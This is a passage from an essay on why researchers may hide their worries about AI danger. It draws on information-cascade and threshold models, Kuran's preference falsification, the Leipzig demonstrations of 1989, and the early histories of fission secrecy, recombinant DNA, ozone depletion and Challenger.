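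Copying silence can also be reasonable. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model in which people have some idea of their place in the order of decisions. Someone who knows she is probably late in that order and sees that few have acted can infer that many others considered acting and decided against it. An AI researcher knows that her field is decades old and has thousands of members. Their silence is some evidence that the danger is small if she believes most of them have thought seriously about it, but hardly any evidence if she thinks most have been busy with other things.

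### Experts can say more than "dangerous" or "safe"

The basic model also leaves out conversation. Researchers publish arguments, question one another after talks and chat over lunch. If they passed on everything they knew, there would be no cascades. But according to the 2021 review, people often do not give all their reasons, especially reasons they got from someone else, and wrong cascades can form and last even when people share some clues. Still, because researchers argue as part of their work, they should be less prone to cascades than diners who choose a restaurant by looking through its window.

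Cascades also depend on people having only a few options. Banerjee notes that if people's choices can closely match their beliefs, those who choose later can work out what they knew. In the example above, every researcher in the wrong cascade says "safe". If they were asked for a probability of danger instead, those with danger clues would say 43% and those with safe clues would say 12%. About 70% of the group would give the higher answer, which would show that most of their clues had indicated danger. The people Grace describes who ask in a light tone whether anyone else can smell burning also reveal a degree of worry that staying in their seats would hide.

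Academics have another reason to break from the herd. Banerjee shows that people herd less when the first person to find the right answer gets a larger reward than those who follow, and he gives academia as an example. But a researcher who warns of a danger that may not appear for twenty years could wait that long for the reward, and her colleagues may think less of her in the meantime.

The basic model has no penalty for speaking out. Suppose we add one, so that researchers will call the technology dangerous only if they are at least 75% sure. The first researcher gets a danger clue, which makes her 70% sure, and she says nothing. The second knows she would have kept quiet with either clue, so he learns nothing from her silence and keeps quiet too. The same is true of everyone after him, so nobody ever speaks. Nobody has been misled, though, and most of them privately think danger is more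 likely than not. They are hiding their own view rather than copying others, but an outsider would see the same silence.

The two problems can also make each other worse. If the second researcher forgets about the cost of speaking and takes his colleague's silence to mean that she had a safe clue, his estimate will fall from 70% to 50%, even if she was only being cautious. This seems the most plausible way for cascades to contribute to silence about AI, because researchers only have to underestimate how much their colleagues are holding back. They don't have to be good at inference.

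### A false alarm can spread the same way

The worked example is symmetric between alarm and calm. If the technology is in fact safe, the labels in the table swap and the numbers stay the same. Two researchers both say "dangerous" with probability 0.195, and in the long run about a quarter of groups settle on a false alarm. A thousand experts could then be warning the public because of two mistaken clues, or one mistaken clue and a coin toss. In the model of Guarino and colleagues, where silence is invisible, a false alarm is the only kind of false cascade that can occur among people who reason correctly.

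Which error is more likely depends on what researchers believed at the start and how sure they need to be before they speak. Suppose they all start out thinking there is a 20% chance of danger. A danger clue raises this to only 37%, so if they speak only when danger is more likely than not, even the first researcher stays silent whatever her clue is. But people often warn of disasters they consider unlikely. If the researchers start at 50% and will speak up about a 10% chance of catastrophe, even a safe clue leaves them at 30%, so they all sound the alarm.

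A false alarm could also spread quickly. The 2021 review describes models in which people choose when to act, and those with weaker evidence wait to see what better-informed people do. No one acts until the best-informed person does, and then the rest follow at once. Outsiders would see a long silence and then sudden agreement, even though all of it rested on one person's evidence. Whether the warnings of 2026 fit this pattern depends on whether the people who spoke later had evidence of their own.

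## How can one disclosure set off many?

A researcher in an information cascade keeps quiet because she has come to doubt her own evidence of danger. Another researcher may sound just as calm but still believe the danger is real. The second researcher would learn nothing new from a public test result, and is waiting for others to voice concern first.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this behavior preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one believes or wants because of social pressure. He developed the idea in a 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Kuran wanted to know why some revolutions surprise nearly everybody, even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as December 1978, the aides of Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the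 revolution from France, were looking for a country that would take him when his visa ran out in April. Kuran argues that people who had come to dislike the Shah's government mostly kept it to themselves, so nobody could tell how many of them there were.

### The price of speaking first

In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments that come from being known to hold a view (reputation) against the discomfort of professing something they don't believe (integrity). That discomfort grows with the distance between their private and public views. People ignore their effect on the outcome, because one voice among thousands can hardly change it. The reward for taking a side rises with the number of people already on it, so the penalty for dissent falls as more people dissent.

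Suppose that the penalty for warning about AI is 10 when nobody else has done so, and that it falls by 1 each time another tenth of the laboratory speaks. A researcher whose discomfort at keeping quiet is 10.5 will speak even if nobody else has. One whose discomfort is 9.5 will speak once a tenth of her colleagues have, and one whose discomfort is 3.5 will wait for seven tenths of them. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must speak before that person will. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that the discomfort of hiding one's view varies from person to person, and the penalty varies too. Someone with a permanent job may therefore speak before a colleague who is more worried about AI but lacks that security.

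Because each person's penalty depends on what the others do, the same group can settle at more than one level of openness. In one of Kuran's examples, silence lasts as long as people expect less than 20% of the group, weighted by influence, to speak out. If they come to expect more, the people with the strongest views speak, then those with slightly weaker views, until everyone has spoken. In another example, the tipping point is 50% and the wave stops at 80%. Kuran measures a group's potential for upheaval by subtracting the jump in expectations needed to start a wave from the size of the possible wave. That gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first group and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the second. Until a wave starts, an outsider sees the same silence in both groups.

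A change in expectations can start a wave, for instance if someone shows how many people have been hiding their views. An anonymous poll could therefore set off the wave it was meant to forecast, although Kuran notes that it could also prompt a government to prevent it. Growing private worry cannot start a wave by itself. Kuran describes a group in which members with a fifth of the total influence hold the strongest possible opposition view, yet nobody voices it.

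A lower penalty for speaking out can also start a wave of disclosures. Kuran thinks this happened in France before 1789 and in Iran, where the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military courts. These popular measures made it safer to criticize him.

### A laboratory of 100 researchers

Small differences between people's thresholds can determine whether a wave happens. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) using a crowd of 100 people who might riot. The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory of 100 researchers who might voice their worries about AI.

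Suppose 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks unprompted. That is enough for the one with a threshold of 1 to speak, those two are enough for the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the researcher whose threshold is 1, the first person still speaks, but everyone else needs to see at least two people speak, so the other 99 stay silent. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist who visited both laboratories would probably describe the scientists in the first as alarmed and those in the second as calm, and dismiss the one who spoke there as a crank.

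This example depends on an unusually even spread of thresholds, but more natural groups can be just as sensitive. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Only a few people speak before the process stops if the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone speaks if it is just above that. The difference in thresholds can be small. About two-thirds of people have thresholds between 13 and 37 when the standard deviation is 12, and between 12 and 38 when it is 13. The table shows what happens in each case if everyone whose threshold has been met speaks the following week.

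| Week | Researchers who have spoken (standard deviation 12) | Researchers who have spoken (standard deviation 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 |

An observer would have trouble telling these laboratories apart during the first month. Even someone who had surveyed both and knew the average threshold would have no reason to expect different results. This makes the timing of a wave hard to predict. It also means that silence in one laboratory and an outcry in another do not show that their members hold different views.

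Chance also affects how many people speak. Suppose each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a large profession, and laboratories of 100 people draw their members from it at random. About 37% of laboratories will have nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody will speak. Another 14% will have exactly one person with a threshold of 0 and nobody with a threshold of 1, so that one person will speak alone. About half of the laboratories will therefore have at most one speaker, although they all recruit from the same profession.

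Real groups may be less sensitive to such accidents than the groups in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individuals' behavior in the model can reduce this sensitivity. In the laboratory where only one person spoke, a single unplanned remark by any of the other 99 would bring the number of speakers to two, and everyone else would then follow. If each of the 99 had a 1% chance of making such a remark, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

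People also pay more attention to their friends. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will act once half of her group has. So far 48 of the 100 have acted, including 15 of her 20 friends. She counts each friend twice, so to her it seems that 63 out of 120 have acted, or 52.5%, and she joins in.

### Being sure of the others

If nobody's threshold is 0, nobody will speak first and set off a wave, even if everyone would be happy to speak alongside others. The group has to speak up together, and it may not do so even if everyone knows that everyone is worried.

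Suppose three researchers, Ruth, Omar and Lena, are all worried, and each would sign a public warning if the other two did. Signing is worth 2 to each of them if all three sign, and −8 if either of the others does not. Not signing is worth 0. If Ruth thinks there is a probability p that both of the others will sign, her expected payoff from signing is 2p − 8(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.8.

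Each of them has confided in the other two, but always in private. Ruth knows that Omar and Lena are worried, but she doesn't know whether they have told each other. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they haven't, in which case Omar will be unsure of Lena and will not sign. Her p is therefore at most 0.7, and she doesn't sign. Omar and Lena reason the same way, so there is no public warning, even though all three know that they are all worried.

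A single conversation among all three would remove this obstacle by making their worry common knowledge. It still would not guarantee that all three sign, since anyone who expected the others to hold back would be right to hold back too. Each also needs to be confident that the others will sign. A pledge to sign only if enough others do would make signing easier, because it removes the risk of signing alone.

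The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, gives an example with ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to bring down a regime. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of taking part that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they all expect nobody to turn out, no single person can make a difference, so nobody turns out. If the same ten people, with the same wishes and costs, instead expect everyone with a cost below about 0.28 to take part, then taking part is worthwhile for exactly those people, and the revolt succeeds about 57% of the time.

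Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) argues that public ceremonies help people act together because each person in the audience sees that everyone else has seen the same thing. Steven Pinker's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025) applies this argument to money, political power and everyday life. An open letter that publishes all its names at once works similarly, at least for the people who sign it.

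### Leipzig in 1989

One of the best-studied waves of disclosure took place in Leipzig, in communist East Germany, in the fall of 1989. Half a million East Germans had joined a revolt in June 1953, which the regime put down violently. According to Lohmann, mass demonstrations were then unheard of until that fall, when people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row.

| Monday | Turnout | Circumstances |
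|---|---|---|
| September 25 | About 5,000 | The police seemed surprised and did not intervene |
| October 2 | Up to 20,000 | Security forces tried to block the march |
| October 9 | 70,000 | The authorities prepared for violence, then held back |
| October 23 | About 250,000 | The country's leader, Erich Honecker, had just resigned |
| November 6 | More than 300,000 | The Berlin Wall fell three days later |

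The first two figures come from the Museum in der Runden Ecke in Leipzig, in its *September 25, 1989* and *October 2, 1989*. The next two come from the online archive German History in Documents and Images, in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)* and *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. The last comes from Lohmann.

The risk fell as the crowds grew. Shortly before the first of these marches, courts had sent many opposition activists to prison for several months. On October 9, people still had good reason to be afraid, and historians have not settled whether there was a special order to shoot that day. After 70,000 people marched and went home unharmed, anyone thinking of joining the next march knew it was much safer than it had seemed. The marches also grew out of the Monday prayers for peace at St. Nicholas' Church, so people knew when and where to meet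 without anyone having to organize them.

Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) covers 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the marches made public some of what people had privately known about how bad the regime was. This undermined the regime, and the marches then slowly died out because they had less left to reveal. Despite the paper's title, this is not an information cascade in the economists' sense. If Lohmann is right, a drop in the number of people speaking out does not mean that people have changed their minds.

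Lohmann's theory also implies that a crowd's size matters less than how far it exceeds expectations. Observers discount protesters they regard as extremists, who would have marched anyway, and learn more when moderates turn out. By the same reasoning, a warning from a researcher known for being calm should persuade more people than one from a lifelong critic of AI.

It is less clear that people joined because others had, since a person who wants the regime gone might see 70,000 marchers and decide that they can manage without her. However, Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, reports that surveys of a Dutch union movement, a West German antinuclear movement and the East German revolution all found that people who expected larger crowds were more likely to take part. Kurzman also quotes a cement worker in Iran who spoke up once he was "certain that the people were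 not for the shah". But in experiments described in Political Science Now's *For Germany's Left, the Bigger the Protest, the Bigger the Party*, expecting a larger turnout made supporters of a left-leaning movement keener to protest and supporters of a right-leaning one less keen.

The survey evidence from Leipzig has a serious weakness. The researchers questioned 1,300 residents in November and December 1990, a year after the protests, when everyone knew they had succeeded. Lohmann doubts that people would have given the same answers about their own influence if the revolution had failed.

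Events outside Leipzig also contributed. Tens of thousands of people had left East Germany that summer through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the museum credits this exodus with prompting those who stayed to protest more openly. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, which uses the survey, likewise attributes the large demonstrations to political events and changed circumstances, combined with existing ways of coordinating. So the marches were probably a wave of disclosure that outside events helped to start and sustain.

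### How to recognize a wave

When many experts begin to voice the same worry, they may be reacting to the same news rather than to each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain, most of them without copying anyone. A dramatic AI accident could prompt a hundred warnings in the same way. It takes several kinds of evidence to distinguish this from a wave of disclosure, in which some experts speak up because others have.

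Most importantly, the speakers must already have held the view. People who say "I have thought this for years" fit the theory, but people who say that last month's results changed their minds do not. These statements are easy to make and hard to check. Kuran notes that after a revolution, people claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did, and that after an election, more people say they voted for the winner than actually did. A private email, diary entry or anonymous survey answer from before the wave of disclosures is much better evidence than a recollection.

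Disclosures should also speed up for a while without a matching increase in new evidence. In the laboratory where everyone eventually spoke, the first 16 people took eight weeks to come forward, and the next 78 took only three more weeks. This pattern is suggestive at best, because news and fashions also spread slowly at first and then quickly. The evidence would be stronger if people spoke soon after colleagues they knew and trusted, or mentioned those colleagues as the reason.

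Finally, the personal consequences of speaking should become milder as more people speak. The first people to speak might lose jobs or friends, while later ones face only a few awkward conversations. Those who come forward late should on average have had more to lose or felt less strongly. If everyone who spoke had already left the industry, or if those who spoke late suffered as much as those who spoke early, something other than milder consequences was leading them to speak. The same standards apply to the warnings of September 2026.

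Statements from people who speak up late are harder to interpret, because social pressure can shift to favor speaking out. Many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini as it became clear who would win. In a laboratory where nearly everyone has signed a warning, a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated may sign to avoid trouble. She would then be falsifying her preferences too, and her signature would make the concern that had been hidden look larger than it was.

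### Does the theory explain waves only afterwards?

A critic could say that this theory can explain anything, because one can always claim afterward that people's thresholds were low enough for them to speak or too high. Surprise doesn't count against the theory either, since Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), which applies it to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world.

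Kurzman raises a related objection. He argues that explaining an event means claiming that anyone who had known its causes at the time would have expected it. But Iranians in 1978 could not predict even their own behavior, because they acted on guesses about what others would do, and these guesses could change suddenly. An explanation that makes the revolution look predictable may therefore misdescribe what it was like to decide whether to join.

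Kuran would accept much of this. He thinks revolutions look inevitable to historians because the upheaval exposes grievances people had hidden, which then become an easy explanation. Historians overlook countries where similar grievances led to no revolution. His own theory could lead to the same mistake, since someone who believes it may assume that people who stay silent are always hiding dissent.

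The best early test of the threshold model was only partly successful. Granovetter describes a 1977 study by David Dozier of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, and then predicted adoption in the other five. The model did far better than standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter urges caution even about the successes, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices.

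Nobody has measured AI researchers' thresholds to that standard, so a forecast of when a wave will come deserves little trust. But the theory predicts that people's anonymous answers will differ from what they say under their own names, and surveys can test this in advance. The size of this gap limits how large a wave of true disclosures can be. If researchers were as calm in anonymous surveys as in public, a sudden rush of warnings would need another explanation, even if many of them said they had been worried all along.

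## What brought expert doubts into the open in earlier cases?

Historians have read the letters, memos and notebooks of scientists who worried about earlier technologies, so they can compare what the scientists wrote in private with what they said in public. Four cases left good records: nuclear fission, the first experiments that joined DNA from different sources, the thinning of the ozone layer, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. For each case, we can ask who was worried in private, what kept them from speaking publicly, what made the worry public, and how long it then took for people to act.

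### Nuclear fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy, though people now quote the remark as a blunder (Backreaction, *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which he limited the claim to "our present knowledge".

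The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose, to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible, but the evidence for this is thin. Rutherford said publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he told an old friend in private that there was no cause for alarm and that he slept "quite soundly at nights". If he had been hiding a fear, he would most likely have admitted it to that friend.

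Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for England, was afraid. In 1933 he realized that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike other atoms and the reaction would spread. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 urged physicists to share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilard expected little success, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Yudkowsky said much the same about AI 82 years later.

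Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea. They thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. They also suspected he wanted the patent for the money, and they found secrecy in science repugnant. None of these objections had much to do with worry about looking afraid.

The danger became more concrete in December 1938, when chemists in Germany split the uranium atom. Szilard, by then in New York, heard about it in January. If the splitting atoms released neutrons, a bomb might be possible, and Germany might build it first. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell his colleague Enrico Fermi that the subject should be kept secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!"

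Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* recount that when he and Rabi asked Fermi to explain his view, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought the odds were higher than Fermi did, and they also disagreed about what caution required. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

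In March 1939 Szilard's and Fermi's teams both found the neutrons. Fermi still wanted to publish, but Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted him, and he agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold the papers back. They then learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had just published the same discovery. Szilard had written to him in February, but only to say that a cable about secrecy might follow. No cable came, and a letter from Fermi two days after Szilard's did not mention secrecy, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped.

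Szilard's friends nevertheless came close to an agreement. They won over a rival group in Washington, the editor of *Physical Review*, two leading British physicists and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr. Joliot-Curie refused in April. According to Weart, he believed in open science and feared that if his team held back, others would publish first and the team would lose its funding. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. Like Ruth, Omar and Lena, each laboratory would do its part only if it was sure the others would do theirs.

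On April 22 the French team published an estimate that each splitting atom released three to four neutrons. The team did not intend this as a warning, but it alarmed governments more than anything Szilard had done. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office within days, and by April 29 officials had met and decided to secure the country's uranium. On April 26 a British minister asked his colleagues to obtain uranium from Belgium. Both governments were taking the first steps toward the race Szilard had hoped to prevent.

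By spring 1939, newspapers were describing bombs that might wreck New York, and Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person could have known that year that such weapons were conceivable. They also looked for signs that many physicists secretly objected to the research on moral grounds, and found none. A few physicists were frightened and said so to their colleagues. Most sincerely thought a bomb was too far off to worry about, and Bohr said that building one would take "the entire efforts of a country".

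The American government moved slowly. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 and an intermediary delivered in October. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and at its first meeting an army officer said it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The committee promised a few thousand dollars for graphite, which arrived the next spring. Until then, according to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Columbia got its first substantial contract, for $40,000, in November 1940, fifteen months after Einstein signed the letter.

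Fission research became secret in June 1940, mainly because of the war. A Berkeley team published a step toward what we now call plutonium without seeing its connection to bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them, and the editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier. He had changed his mind because German troops were chasing the remains of the French army, not because of the physics.

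Breit's plan also reduced what authors lost by withholding their papers. They would keep the original date of their discovery, and Breit expected to publish their papers later and credit them for their public spirit. Szilard had earlier suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back their results, since they had no established reputation to rely on.

The self-censorship may have mattered a great deal. That spring, Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on using it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, lists Fermi among the foreign-born physicists behind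 the early push for secrecy and gives no indication of how long he had resisted it.

### The forecasts of Fermi and Wilbur Wright

Yudkowsky used two old forecasts to argue that there will be no clear sign before AI arrives. He wrote that Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one himself. The 90% apparently comes from Szilard's story, in which Fermi put the chance that a chain reaction was possible at 10%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky's later book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the 10% figure.

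The number is about right, but it is weak evidence. Szilard is the only source for it here, and he told the story many years later. Fermi gave the figure in conversation, before anyone had looked for the neutrons, and his own experiment found them within about two months. He had already raised the possibility himself at a meeting in Washington, and a news report that February quoted him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. Still, he was in no hurry, and spent the summer of 1939 studying cosmic rays. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but he had lost the citation, so the claim is best left out.

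The other forecast is Wilbur Wright's. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur told his brother Orville that such flight was fifty years away. This matches a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes reproduces. But in a written account quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur said he had predicted that people would fly, though not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the prediction as a thousand years. We have only these recollections of what Wilbur said.

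They do agree that Wilbur was pessimistic. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. Octave Chanute, an experienced glider builder who was with them, said their results were the best anyone had achieved, but Wilbur considered the experiments a failure given the time and money they had spent. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers were almost ready to give up aeronautics until Chanute invited them to speak to a society of engineers. Chanute, an outside observer, had a better sense of how close they were than Wilbur did. Wilbur was also tired and complaining to his brother rather than giving a considered expert forecast.

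### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus could cause tumors in rodents, and the bacteria were a kind that lives in the human gut. One of his students described the plan at a course in New York State. The instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg and asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg was annoyed at first, but when he asked colleagues, he found he could not rule out the danger, and he put off the experiment.

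Two years later, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that it had become easy to join DNA from different sources. Some of them took their concerns to the organizers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who set aside a few minutes for the subject on the last day. A large majority voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, but only a narrow majority voted to publish the letter as well. Many of these scientists were evidently willing to raise concerns among colleagues but not in public. The journal *Science* published Singer and Söll's letter in September 1973.

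The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, and the committee's letter appeared in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and giving them DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumors. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The eleven signers included Berg, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own work had prompted the concern. The letter was easier to believe because the delay would also hold up their own research. Szilard's campaign in 1939 had no one of Fermi's standing who would willingly accept a similar limit on their own work.

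In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should replace the pause. As Grace notes, some scientists opposed the effort until the end. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but now wanted the restrictions lifted. Most of the others agreed that research should resume with precautions that became stricter as the risk increased, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of this research in the United States, issued rules along these lines in June 1976.

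Federal rules came less than three years after the first published letter, although there had been no accident and nobody had shown that the experiments were harmful. This is the best historical example of Grace's gradual process.

Several things made it easier than it would be for most dangers. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those laboratories depended on the same funders. The pause lasted only seven months and covered only some of the work. The feared experiments were also about to happen. Badash and colleagues mention this as a difference from 1939, when most physicists thought any bomb would be a job for the next generation.

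### The ozone layer

Late in 1973, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Rowland told his wife that the work was going well, but that it might mean the end of the world.

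The two of them kept this worry mostly to themselves for about half a year, while they checked their calculations and waited for *Nature* to print the paper. It appeared in June 1974, but few people noticed until that September, when the two held a press conference at a meeting of chemists and called for a ban. Hidden concern was therefore never much of an obstacle. Real uncertainty about the size of the effect delayed action, as did an industry with strong reason to emphasize that uncertainty.

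DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said the theory that they deplete ozone was unproven and that it would be wrong to destroy a valuable business over a hypothesis. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harming people's health by depleting ozone. It did not say who would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

The National Academy of Sciences reported in September 1976 that the theory was probably right and that continued use of CFCs might eventually destroy around 7% of the ozone. Grace considers this report the closest thing to a fire alarm in this case, because several countries then banned CFCs in spray cans. But she points out that a small group of worried people had prompted the investigation, and compares them to someone who smells smoke, finds a fire and comes back to tell friends. The report was also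 an unusual alarm because it advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. Within weeks, American agencies announced a ban on most uses of CFCs in spray cans anyway, and it took effect in 1978.

Concern then faded. Other uses of CFCs grew, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. Newer models predicted less damage, and by 1984 the Academy expected an ozone loss of only 2% to 4%. This decline in concern does not fit a pattern in which concern only grows, but it was reasonable because the evidence had become more reassuring.

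In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station was dropping each spring to about 40% below its level in the 1960s and early 1970s. No model had predicted this. Farman had seen strangely low readings as early as 1982, but he suspected his aging instrument and had a new one sent out. He was also puzzled that NASA had reported nothing, although its satellite measured ozone over the whole planet. The satellite had recorded the same low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as possible errors. Farman had taken NASA's silence as evidence that nothing was wrong, much like the players in the London experiment who saw that nobody else had invested.

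Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after Farman's paper and 13 years after Molina and Rowland's. It required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a ban. Pictures of the ozone hole had frightened the public, and the hole probably sped up a process that had already begun. Countries had agreed to cooperate on the problem in March 1985, two months before the discovery appeared in print. The negotiators in Montreal did not yet have proof that CFCs had caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later said that the talks had not relied on the hole.

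DuPont took longer to convince. Early in March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFC production. Later that month, a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### The Challenger launch

The engineers who worried about Challenger put their fears in writing. The shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, examined the seals after a cold launch in January 1985 and found that hot gas had leaked past some of them. That July he warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives. NASA had put a formal restriction on launches because of the problem, but the official in charge waived it for each flight.

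On the evening of January 27, 1986, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing for the next morning's launch. In a teleconference with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida, Thiokol's engineers in Utah argued that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and the company recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The NASA officials were angry, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

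Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, repeated their case and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. A senior manager then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed about half an hour later, the managers recommended launching. A NASA official asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

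The engineers were silent, like the people in the smoke-filled room, but for a different reason. They had lost an argument with people who had power over their work. Everyone on the call had heard them object an hour before, so nobody there could have mistaken their silence for calm. The NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch were the ones who got a false impression, because they never learned that the engineers had objected.

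The engineers had also argued their case badly. They charted only the flights with damaged seals, and because one of those had taken place on a warm day, temperature did not seem to matter much. All four flights below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. A chart of all the flights would have made the pattern much harder to dismiss.

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. NASA's first public statements did not mention the teleconference. On February 10, in a closed session of the presidential commission investigating the accident, a NASA manager gave a vague account of Thiokol's concerns. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had refused to sign the launch recommendation, stood up at the back of the room and said his company had recommended against launching. Public hearings followed that month. Thiokol moved McDonald and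 Boisjoly to lesser jobs, and reversed McDonald's demotion only after members of Congress protested. The shuttle did not fly again until September 1988, after McDonald led the redesign of the joint.

The investigation also revealed that private and official estimates of the risk had differed widely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

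"Suppression" may be too strong a word for all this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that nobody at NASA knowingly took a reckless gamble. In her view, engineers and managers, including many who later seemed prophetic, had seen slightly damaged seals on flight after flight and gradually come to accept them as normal. Her account fits the years before 1986 well and the evening before the launch less well, because by then Boisjoly and Thompson were plainly afraid.

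### Alarm, escalation or suppression

| Case | Who was worried early | Main obstacle | What made it public | Time to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Szilard and a few other refugees | Sincere doubt and the tradition of open science | Ordinary research papers, spring 1939 | Days in Germany and Britain; 16 months from Szilard's first request in New York to journal censorship |
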